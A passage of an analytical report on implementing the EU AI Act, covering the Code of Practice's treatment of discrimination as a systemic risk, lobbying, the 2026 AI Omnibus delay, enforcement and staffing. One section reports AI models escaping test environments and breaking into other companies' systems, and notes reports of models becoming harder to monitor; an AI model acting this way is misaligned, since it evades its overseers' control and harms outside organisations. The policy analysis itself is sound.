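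CDT also found a contradiction within the third draft. Providers had to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but did not have to share this information with the companies building on their models. The drafters were relying on those companies to prevent discrimination while letting providers withhold some of the information this required. This objection is stronger than a general complaint about missing protection, because it applies even if bias is best dealt with in the products built on a model.

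### The letters of March and April

Later in March, politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had represented Spain's Council presidency, and seven current or former members of the Parliament from four political groups. Among the seven were Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had disagreed in 2023 about how strictly to treat general-purpose AI. The letter said the negotiators had never intended the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. The signatories argued that legislators should decide such a basic question, and that a code of practice could not narrow what they had decided.

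Civil society participants followed with a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, which was circulating by April and answered the drafters' arguments one by one. The drafters had hoped to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to address human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out discrimination. They also rejected the argument that the duties of product makers released model developers from their own, because bias can begin with the data a developer chooses and the way it trains the model, before any customer is involved.

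The signatories included CDT Europe, the children's charity 5Rights, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work mainly on large-scale risks from advanced AI, also signed. These two groups' four main concerns were already on the compulsory list, so they gained little for themselves by defending discrimination's place on it.

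The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was not among the signatories. In its 2025 entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, it asked instead for qualified and independent outsiders to test the models. This suggests different priorities, but it does not show that FLI wanted discrimination removed, and independent testers could look for bias as well as for help with weapons.

### Testing both readings against the Act

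The negotiators thought the drafters had confused the criteria for the upper tier with the duties of providers whose models meet them. On their reading, a model qualifies because of its capabilities or reach, and its provider must then assess every systemic risk to health, safety, rights or society, whether or not an advanced capability causes it.

Article 3(65) is a problem for this reading because it puts the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of the risk, not in the rule on classifying models. If every large-scale harm from an upper-tier model counted, these words would have almost no effect. A letter that some negotiators wrote more than a year after the deal cannot remove them, because courts interpret the law that the Parliament and the Council adopted. The other governments that approved the law did not sign the letter.

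The drafters' reading is hard to apply to models that matter because they are popular. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which its makers say used too little computation to reach the Act's threshold. The Commission could still place such a model in the upper tier because of its number of users. But if only frontier capabilities could give rise to systemic risks, DeepSeek would have to assess systemic risks even though the model posed very few. Lawmakers are unlikely to have created a second route into the tier to produce that result.

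Recital 110 also supports the negotiators' position, since it expressly mentions bias and discrimination. Laura Caroli, who advised Benifei on the Act, and her co-authors explain in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that lawmakers deliberately took almost all of the recital from the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. The mention of discrimination was therefore intentional. But the Hiroshima code does not require a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Lawmakers combined its broad list with a narrower definition, which caused much of the later trouble.

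There is also evidence against the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to capability. CDT cites research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues on what language models infer about people's character and employability from their dialect. Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones, but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. One study of one dialect cannot show that bias generally grows with capability, but it does show that a provider cannot rule this out without testing.

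The text is best read as covering discrimination that advanced capabilities make substantially worse; neither reading fits all of it. The third draft did not meet even this narrower standard. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks and does not let them choose which ones. The draft's preamble acknowledged that a gap in the Code would not release providers from their duties under the Act, but a company that followed the Code's list could still have believed it had done enough.

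### What changed in the final text

The final rules on systemic risk are by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. They kept four compulsory risks and called them "specified systemic risks":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
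- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The last of these includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. That could cover a campaign of false messages aimed at a minority, but not a hiring tool that gives members of that minority low scores.

A second procedure covers all other risks. Providers must compile a list of possible systemic risks in five categories: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues add examples that providers "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. Providers then analyse the nature and sources of each listed risk and decide which are systemic.

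This restored part of what the third draft had removed. Providers must now consider risks to rights and describe in a report to the AI Office how they decided which risks were systemic. "Discriminatory bias" is still listed among the possible sources of risk, in wording similar to that of all the drafts. A new entry covers capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

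The final text lets a provider decide that discrimination is irrelevant to its model, but not that biological weapons or loss of control are. Torchio and Goodger are therefore only half right when they welcome it for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks, and they themselves want a later revision to add discrimination to the list. They thank experts from Pour Demain and FLI for contributing to their brief, another sign that the two communities could work together on this.

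The drafters also kept outside evaluation, which FLI had wanted, with an exception for models similar to ones already found safe. According to Torchio and Goodger, the drafters removed protections for whistleblowers and a requirement that providers assess the adequacy of their own measures. Full reports are due only when a model is released, so an authority may not learn of a danger until a company has been using the model internally for months. This is a setback mainly for people who worry about control of AI.

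### A model that ranks job applicants unfairly

A hypothetical case shows how the two procedures differ. A company has trained a model far above the computation threshold, and makers of hiring tools use it to rank applicants. To test the model, the company prepares pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, which is German on one and Turkish on the other. Its previous model shortlisted 20 percent of the CVs with German names and 18 percent of those with Turkish names.

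Non-discrimination is among the Code's examples, so the company has to consider it. It must then check the three conditions of Article 3(65), which the Code calls essential characteristics. The bias can clearly spread through hiring tools. If the company also accepts that the impact is significant, the result depends on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and therefore on what has changed since the previous model.

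| What the test and the sales figures show | Gap in shortlisting | Applications with Turkish names per year | Shortlist places lost | Likely result under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is as biased as the old one and as widely used | 2 points | 500,000 | 10,000 | Not systemic, because a weaker model has the same fault |
| The new model is better at inferring origin from schools and hobbies | 6 points | 500,000 | 30,000 | Systemic, because a new capability makes the bias worse |
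| The bias is unchanged, but the better model has won ten times as many users | 2 points | 5 million | 100,000 | Disputed |

The third situation does the most damage, but how the Code applies to it is the least certain. A risk that grows with a model's reach has one of the Code's "contributing characteristics", but these do not replace the essential ones. The company could argue that popularity is not a capability. The AI Office could reply that the model became popular because of its capabilities, and that Article 3(65) itself mentions reach. Under the interpretation in the negotiators' letter, the company would have to act in all three situations.

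If the company accepts that the risk is systemic, it must describe how the harm could come about, test the model with up-to-date methods, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release. It must also define what level of risk it considers acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must use tiers based on what a model can do. For discrimination, if tiers are unsuitable, the company may use another criterion, such as a gap of no more than half a percentage point.

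A model with a gap of six points would fail, and the company could not release it until it had dealt with the problem. The company might retrain the model and repeat the test, or it might forbid customers to use the model for hiring, since the Code lists restrictions on use among the possible responses. Such a restriction would resemble the disclaimer that campaigners fought in 2022, but the company would now have to show that it made the remaining risk acceptable.

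If the company decides that the risk is not systemic, none of this is required. The company explains its decision in its report, and the AI Office can question that decision. This is more than the third draft offered, but it relies on officials noticing a weak explanation in a long document. If the same model could help someone make a nerve agent, the company would have to follow the whole procedure whatever it thought of the danger.

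Testing at this level could reveal a fault that individual employers would never see. If the gap is two percentage points, an employer who receives 50 applications with Turkish names would shortlist nine instead of ten, which looks like chance, but the pattern is obvious across 500,000 applications.

Even if the company follows the procedure correctly, the procedure may miss bias that comes from a toolmaker's own data. It also does not apply to less powerful models, however many employers use them. The Code gives an applicant with a Turkish name no notice, explanation or right to complain, which only the high-risk rules and other laws could provide. CDT points out that the Act counts a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights as a serious incident. A proven case of discrimination caused by the model could therefore oblige the company to report it and reconsider the risk, but the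 evidence would come from people the model had already harmed.

### The part played by industry

Because the Code was voluntary, the companies could refuse to sign it, an advantage that lobbyists lack with an ordinary law. Rejection by the largest developers would have embarrassed the Commission. According to the joint letter, the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code to win signatures.

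Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, investigated the drafting of the Code using interviews and leaked lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups concluded that technology companies enjoyed "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

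Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access during the last stage. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, so this complaint too came partly from the catastrophic risk side. Experts in the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger's think tank that the process had become less transparent around the time of the third draft. In June, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory took their concerns about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

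This is good evidence of unequal access and of pressure for a lighter Code, but weaker evidence about discrimination. Meta's complaint concerned the whole draft, and the four risks that remained were also the most expensive to test for. Companies also disagreed about which risks to list. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, called the four selected risks a fundamental problem in its comments, *EU AI Act*, and said they would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Like CDT Europe, it wanted more attention to immediate concerns.

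The drafters described a more direct influence, the safety frameworks that large developers already had. These concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and researchers who worried about catastrophe had helped to design some of them. Industry's wish for familiar rules and the catastrophic risk community's view of the danger therefore led to much the same list. The chairs' backgrounds cannot explain the change by themselves, since the same people had put discrimination on the compulsory list in November and December. Pressure to simplify the Code fits the timing better, and the Act's capability-based definition gave the drafters a legal reason to drop discrimination from that list first.

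### Who signed

The final text of the Code appeared ten weeks after the date set in the Act. Virkkunen invited every provider to sign and said the Code was "aligned with their needs", according to a press release quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* reports that by 30 July Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing and Meta had refused. In August, EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Amazon had signed too. The Commission and the board of national authorities approved the Code that month.

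The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its duties, so the AI Office can still object if a signatory overlooks a systemic risk. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act as the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It therefore accepted the Code's procedure for systemic risks, including the duty to consider discrimination.

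## High-risk rules postponed, model rules enforced, November 2025 to December 2026

When companies signed the Code of Practice in August 2025, the European Commission could not fine them for another year. Its powers over model developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the same day as the duties for most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and credit scores. The powers began on time, but the AI Omnibus, which took effect six days before the deadline, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028.

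### The Commission's case for delay

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, together with changes to the EU's rules on data and cybersecurity (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that it wanted to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens on people, businesses and administrations".

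The more practical reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but leaves the way to measure accuracy to standards. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes, reported that members of the Parliament supported a postponement because key standards might not be ready by August 2026. Without them, a small company selling a hiring tool would have had to guess which tests an authority would accept, and might have had to redo the work later.

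Critics of the delay replied that the Commission should have provided guidance and money for the authorities instead of reopening the law. That criticism is fair, but guidance and money would not have helped a company facing the August deadline without a standard to follow. The lack of standards is a good reason to wait until they exist, but it does not justify the permanent changes the Omnibus also made.

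The competitiveness argument is weaker. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund doubt that the Act explains Europe's lag in AI, since many of its provisions had not yet taken effect (reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*). They point to fragmented capital markets, energy costs and a shortage of talent and computing power. Companies may still hold back investment because they expect future rules to be expensive, but repealing the Act would not fix these other problems.

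### Germany and the machinery exemption

On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its members wanted fixed dates for the delay so that companies could plan. The Parliament and the national governments therefore agreed on the main point before negotiations began.

The talks nevertheless broke down in April, over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in the Parliament, with Germany's support, wanted these products to follow the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act, according to press reports summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The day before the meeting, the parliamentary group of his coalition partners, the Social Democrats, wrote to its European colleagues under the heading "VERY URGENT!",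 warning that the change would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that took machinery out of the Act's general high-risk rules but kept toys, medical devices and other products under them. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and it became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

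The exemption could reduce protection for workers whose pace is set by a factory machine. Machinery law is well suited to checking whether the machine might crush someone's hand, but much less suited to checking whether its software gives older workers targets they cannot meet. Software that assigns tasks or monitors staff may still count as high-risk under the Act's separate rules on employment, which would limit the loss. How much protection workers lose also depends on the AI requirements that the Commission is supposed to add to the machinery rules but has not finished.

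AlgorithmWatch, a German organization, opposed the exemption that the German government had demanded, so "German" is a particularly poor label for the accountability side in this dispute.

### What the dates mean for an applicant and a developer

| | Maker of a hiring tool | Developer of a powerful general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
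| Authorities can enforce them from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Products already on the market | May stay outside the rules unless the maker substantially modifies them | Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 |
| Main guide to compliance | European standards, still unfinished in spring 2026 | Code of Practice, finished in July 2025 |
| Enforcer | National authorities | AI Office |

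Suppose a company rejects a job applicant in October 2026 after a hiring tool gives her a low score. Under the original timetable, the toolmaker would already have had to manage the tool's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. None of this is compulsory yet. The applicant can still sue under discrimination law or rely on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, as the person in the SCHUFA case did. But she must do so without the records the Act would have required, which an authority would use to find out whether the tool was unfair.

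In the earlier example, applicants with Turkish names lost 10,000 shortlist places a year because a model ranked their CVs slightly lower. If the high-risk rules would have removed that bias, these applicants lose about 13,000 places because of the 16-month delay.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer. A toolmaker that starts selling before December 2027 may avoid the full duties until it substantially modifies the tool, and an employer could still be using that tool in 2032. This gives toolmakers a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor.

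Developers of powerful models, by contrast, now face enforcement. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

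The rejected applicant could complain to the AI Office about the model behind the hiring tool. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that anyone may report a suspected breach within the office's exclusive remit. But she would first have to find out which model the tool used, then show that its developer had broken a rule. The Act does not require developers of ordinary models to correct bias.

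### What nine organisations said was lost

In June 2026, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International and five other groups published a joint analysis, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), and urged the Parliament to reject the deal. They feared that companies would learn to treat the time before an adopted law takes effect as a second chance to weaken it.

Besides the delay and the machinery exemption, they objected to several smaller changes:

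- Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million can use simplified documentation. A company of this size could easily build a fraud score for a whole country's benefits system.
- Public bodies that protect fundamental rights must rely more on the market authorities to get documents about a high-risk system.
- Employers and other users have a weaker duty to make sure that their staff understand AI.
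- The definition of a safety component now leaves out software that only improves efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The groups did stop one proposal, the Commission's plan to abolish a registration requirement. A provider that uses the 2023 filter to exempt its own system from the high-risk rules must register the system in a public database. Without this requirement, authorities would not have known which companies had exempted themselves. The final law keeps it, but the public entry no longer has to give the company's reasons or the countries where it sells the system.

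Fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) also survived, despite industry pressure to remove or replace them. Deployers may now refer to parts of the data protection assessment they already carry out under the GDPR. This saves work where the two overlap, but a benefits office could handle personal data securely and still turn away people entitled to help. In November 2026 the AI Office published a draft FRIA template, developed with advice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template could stop deployers treating the data protection assessment as a substitute, but they will not have to use it until December 2027.

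One of the groups' objections conflicts with another aim of the accountability side. The Omnibus lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The groups feared this would make using such data routine, especially in systems with little supervision. But an auditor needs such data to find a bias like the one in the earlier fraud-score example. AlgorithmWatch's summary, *The AI Omnibus*, accepts that bias detection matters, so the disagreement is mainly about safeguards.

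### New bans on intimate images

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

The nine organisations called these harms real and severe but criticised the ban on intimate images. They thought its wording focused too much on whether a person was identifiable and too little on consent, and might affect sexual health information or security research. They also pointed out that the police may still use emotion recognition, which civil society had asked the EU in 2021 to ban.

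The bans suggest that politicians had not entirely lost interest in present harm. Legislators agreed on them in about half a year, in response to injuries to identifiable people. They acted much faster on these images than on hiring software, whose victims often don't know that a machine harmed them.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Under the heading "Simple request for information", it asked about their compliance, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before that month as very cooperative. His firm represents model providers, so he saw this from their side.

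Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor a model's use after its release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright law. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

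Virkkunen did not mention discrimination, which fits the accountability side's fear that the AI Office would concentrate on other dangers, but she was giving an interview, not a full list of the questions. The questions about Article 55 may well have covered how companies decided which risks were systemic. The requests also did not follow the catastrophic risk agenda closely, since so many were about copyright, which is not a central concern of either community.

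According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, a draft procedure from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to ten years in total.

### The hacking incidents of July 2026

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called this the first documented case of an AI agent leaving its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

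The incidents resembled the loss of control that many people had dismissed as speculation, though they were nowhere near an extinction. They also exposed a weakness in the rules meant to prevent such a loss. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the break-in at Hugging Face fell into a grey area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain had argued in the spring that the rules on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including its training, if the developer plans to sell it in the EU. That interpretation fits Article 55, which mentions risks from development, but it would not help with a model that a company never intended to release.

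The politicians Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had disagreed in 2023 about how strict the Act should be, both criticised the Commission's response. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

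### Too few inspectors

In a written reply before the August deadline, Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). Stan put the safety unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. The Commission then announced 38 more staff for the AI Office. Voss had said in 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

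Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, gives reasons for the slow recruitment. The office offered salaries between about $55,000 and $120,000, while leading AI companies paid some technical staff millions. It could hire only EU citizens, and applicants often took other jobs during the months-long wait. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget, and had around 250 staff by August 2025.

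More staff would not solve every problem, because companies still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, as Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams could see how a company tests its models, but they would still need a standard for judging whether the tests were good enough.

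The authorities responsible for high-risk systems were even less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point for market supervision. If the high-risk duties had started in August, rejected applicants in many countries might have had nobody to complain to.

### Effective altruism in the safety unit

In March 2026 the news service MLex reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) contrasted the movement with an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights, and wrote that effective altruism's catastrophe-focused agenda held "increasing sway". The AI Office does not appear to have replied publicly.

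Many of the unit's staff could plausibly have such links, because few people know how to test whether a model can help make a weapon or avoid supervision, and effective altruist donors have paid for much of the research on these questions. But a link can be anything from a past grant to a firm belief that the far future matters most. Virkkunen said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and Transformer names early recruits from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute as well as Oxford.

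It is harder to show that these officials changed the EU's priorities. The Code of Practice already required signatories whose models carry systemic risk to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so officials unfamiliar with effective altruism would also have to ask about them. After the break-ins in July, almost any regulator would have asked about security.

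Officials' beliefs could matter more where the Code gives them a choice. If a developer decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model, an AI Office official has to decide whether to challenge that. If the office repeatedly accepted weak explanations without question, that would be good evidence for Bertuzzi's concern. The Commission's public statement at the start of enforcement still listed "threats to fundamental rights" among the systemic risks.

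### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Act set up two outside advisory bodies. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Advisory Forum, which includes companies, civil society and researchers, has no comparable power.

| Body | Leaders in November 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chair | First executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge |
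| Scientific Panel | Nicolas Moës, vice-chair | Has headed The Future Society |
| Advisory Forum | Laura Lázaro Cabrera, co-chair | Deputy director of CDT Europe, which works on human rights |
| Advisory Forum | Catarina Santos Nunes, co-chair | Chief operating and compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company |

People with a background in catastrophic risk thus lead the panel, which has the stronger power, while the accountability side and business jointly lead the other body. Legislators gave the panel its power before anyone had appointed its members, and researchers who study the risks of advanced models are an obvious choice for a body that warns about those risks, so this arrangement is less suspicious than it looks.

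The Forum's late start did more harm to the accountability side. The Commission stopped taking applications in September 2025, but seven months later the Forum still did not exist. In the spring of 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the only formal channel for civil society to take part in implementing the Act was still missing. Without it, the Commission had discussed the Omnibus in "reality checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. The Forum elected its co-chairs on 16 November, nearly four months after the Omnibus took effect.

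### The letter of November 2026

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the EU's heads of government, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically during the year. Their main example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could carry out complex cyberattacks, and they also cited the attacks by models that had escaped their developers' control.

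The signatories wanted the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, if companies' answers were unsatisfactory. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies reported, such as how much computation they had used, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Their third demand was support for an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada had proposed.

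Each community was now mainly defending its own half of the Act. None of the demands in Uuk's summary concerns the postponed high-risk rules, and the nine rights organisations had said almost nothing in June about how the AI Office should supervise powerful models. The omission in Uuk's summary does not show indifference, because The Future Society and Pour Demain had joined the rights groups in 2025 in defending the Code's coverage of discrimination.

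### Why the high-risk rules fell behind

The lack of standards for high-risk systems explains much of the difference in timing. Model developers had a Code approved a year before enforcement, while the makers of high-risk systems had no equivalent. The divide between the two accounts of AI harm may have contributed indirectly. Experts on catastrophic risk had helped to write the Code, whereas the standards for hiring tools and credit scores depended on slower bodies in which industry had more influence. The accountability groups had warned about this in 2021. But standards for dozens of different uses would have taken longer to write in any case.

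Politicians were so willing to accept the delay because they wanted to keep European industry competitive. The high-risk rules affect large numbers of European employers, banks and manufacturers, whereas most developers of the most powerful models are American. A German chancellor who wants to help German industry therefore has much more to gain from relaxing the rules on machines than the rules on OpenAI.

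Lobbying is the best explanation for the machinery exemption, because missing standards could have justified only a delay. The nine organisations describe intense pressure from industry and Berlin, and the collapse of the April talks shows how much the issue mattered to both sides. This pressure is difficult to separate from concern about competitiveness, since Merz may have agreed with the companies before they lobbied him.

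The timing suggests that fear of catastrophe does not explain why the Commission chose to postpone the high-risk rules rather than the model rules. It proposed the delay in November 2025, months before Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face made it harder to argue for postponing the model rules as well. There is also no evidence that groups like FLI or The Future Society asked for the delay.

The two communities might have achieved more by campaigning together, as they had in 2022. They would still have had little chance of preventing the delay, which the Parliament supported by 569 votes to 45. They would have had a better chance with the machinery exemption, over which several governments and the centre-left had been willing to let the talks fail.

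## Where the two accounts can be reconciled

Academics were suggesting ways to reconcile the two communities three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The earliest suggestions dealt with researchers' attitudes and vocabulary. Later ones dealt with policy, the causes of catastrophe and the meaning of safety, and are more useful to people who apply European law.

### From common interests to common policies

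Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Many futurists start from the ethical principle that all lives count equally, which they take to include future lives, so they look for technologies that could affect a great many of them. Presentists start from the AI that exists and ask what it does to society. Baum found it ironic that futurists can use the equal value of lives to give racial bias a low priority, since opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle.

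Baum wanted both sides to unite against the view that researchers should develop AI for its intellectual interest and leave the consequences to others. Both sides could support technical work that makes any AI safer, and governments that learned to regulate present systems would be better prepared for later ones. Uniting against that view made more sense in 2018 than it does now, because the largest AI companies all claim to work for the benefit of society and campaigners can no longer identify their allies by that commitment.

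Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave each side a reason to read the other's work. Policies and collaborations on present problems could affect what happens decades later, and people who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. Forecasting would help the accountability groups, which often learn of a harm only after it has hurt people. But reading each other's work does not settle what the two groups should do when they want different things from the same regulator.

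Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, because "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. They give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who tried to refute Nick Bostrom with a survey suggesting that superintelligence was far off, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Applied to concerns about the AI Act, the four questions give a more varied picture than two camps would:

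| Concern | AI required | When the effects occur | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified applicants | Existing | Now, though a lost career lasts decades | Well documented | Grave for individuals |
| Constant surveillance becomes normal | Existing | Over decades | Partly documented | Whole societies |
| A model helps to attack a power grid | Existing or slightly better | Within hours | Skills documented, scale uncertain | Millions of people |
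| People permanently lose control of AI | Much more advanced | Permanently | Disputed | All of humanity |

The two middle concerns fit neither stereotype, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this was why researchers had neglected one of them, the lasting effects of existing AI. They also identified a tension, which is that the most extreme problems tend to be the least certain. Even with better vocabulary, people must still decide how much certainty to give up for the chance of preventing something worse.

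Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, made the proposal with the most direct use in Brussels, where Stix was then coordinating the Commission's expert group on AI. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They recommend this when a problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying disagreement soon.

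They name four policy areas where it might work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection against opaque surveillance and manipulation. In the last area, one side wants to protect people's privacy and autonomy today and the other fears that a future government could use the same tools to make its own values permanent, so both can support a law that limits the tools.

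The joint letter of October 2022 was an agreement of this kind, and it had two of the weaknesses that Stix and Maas had predicted. Such agreements can be brittle, because the parties have not worked out where their common ground ends. The signatories had no shared position on priorities once lawmakers offered them less than they had asked for. Such agreements can also be too vague. Both communities could accept the phrase "systemic risk" in 2023, but by 2025 they were arguing against the drafters of the Code of Practice to keep discrimination within its meaning.

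Stix and Maas add a less obvious danger, that two groups who quickly agree on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both to a better policy.

### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

An agreement that leaves reasons aside would be unnecessary if the two sides were worried about the same process. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that they may be. The usual account of existential risk is "decisive": a superintelligent system takes over in a single event. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" alternative, which works in five steps:

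1. Different AI systems do limited damage in different places. One spreads false news, another exposes personal data, a third puts people out of work.
2. The damage spreads to whatever depends on the affected institution. A loss of trust in the news, for example, makes it harder to hold an election.
3. The harms reinforce each other. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
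4. Society loses its ability to correct itself, so each new problem does more lasting damage than the one before.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which people cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated images have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people distrust official instructions, governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

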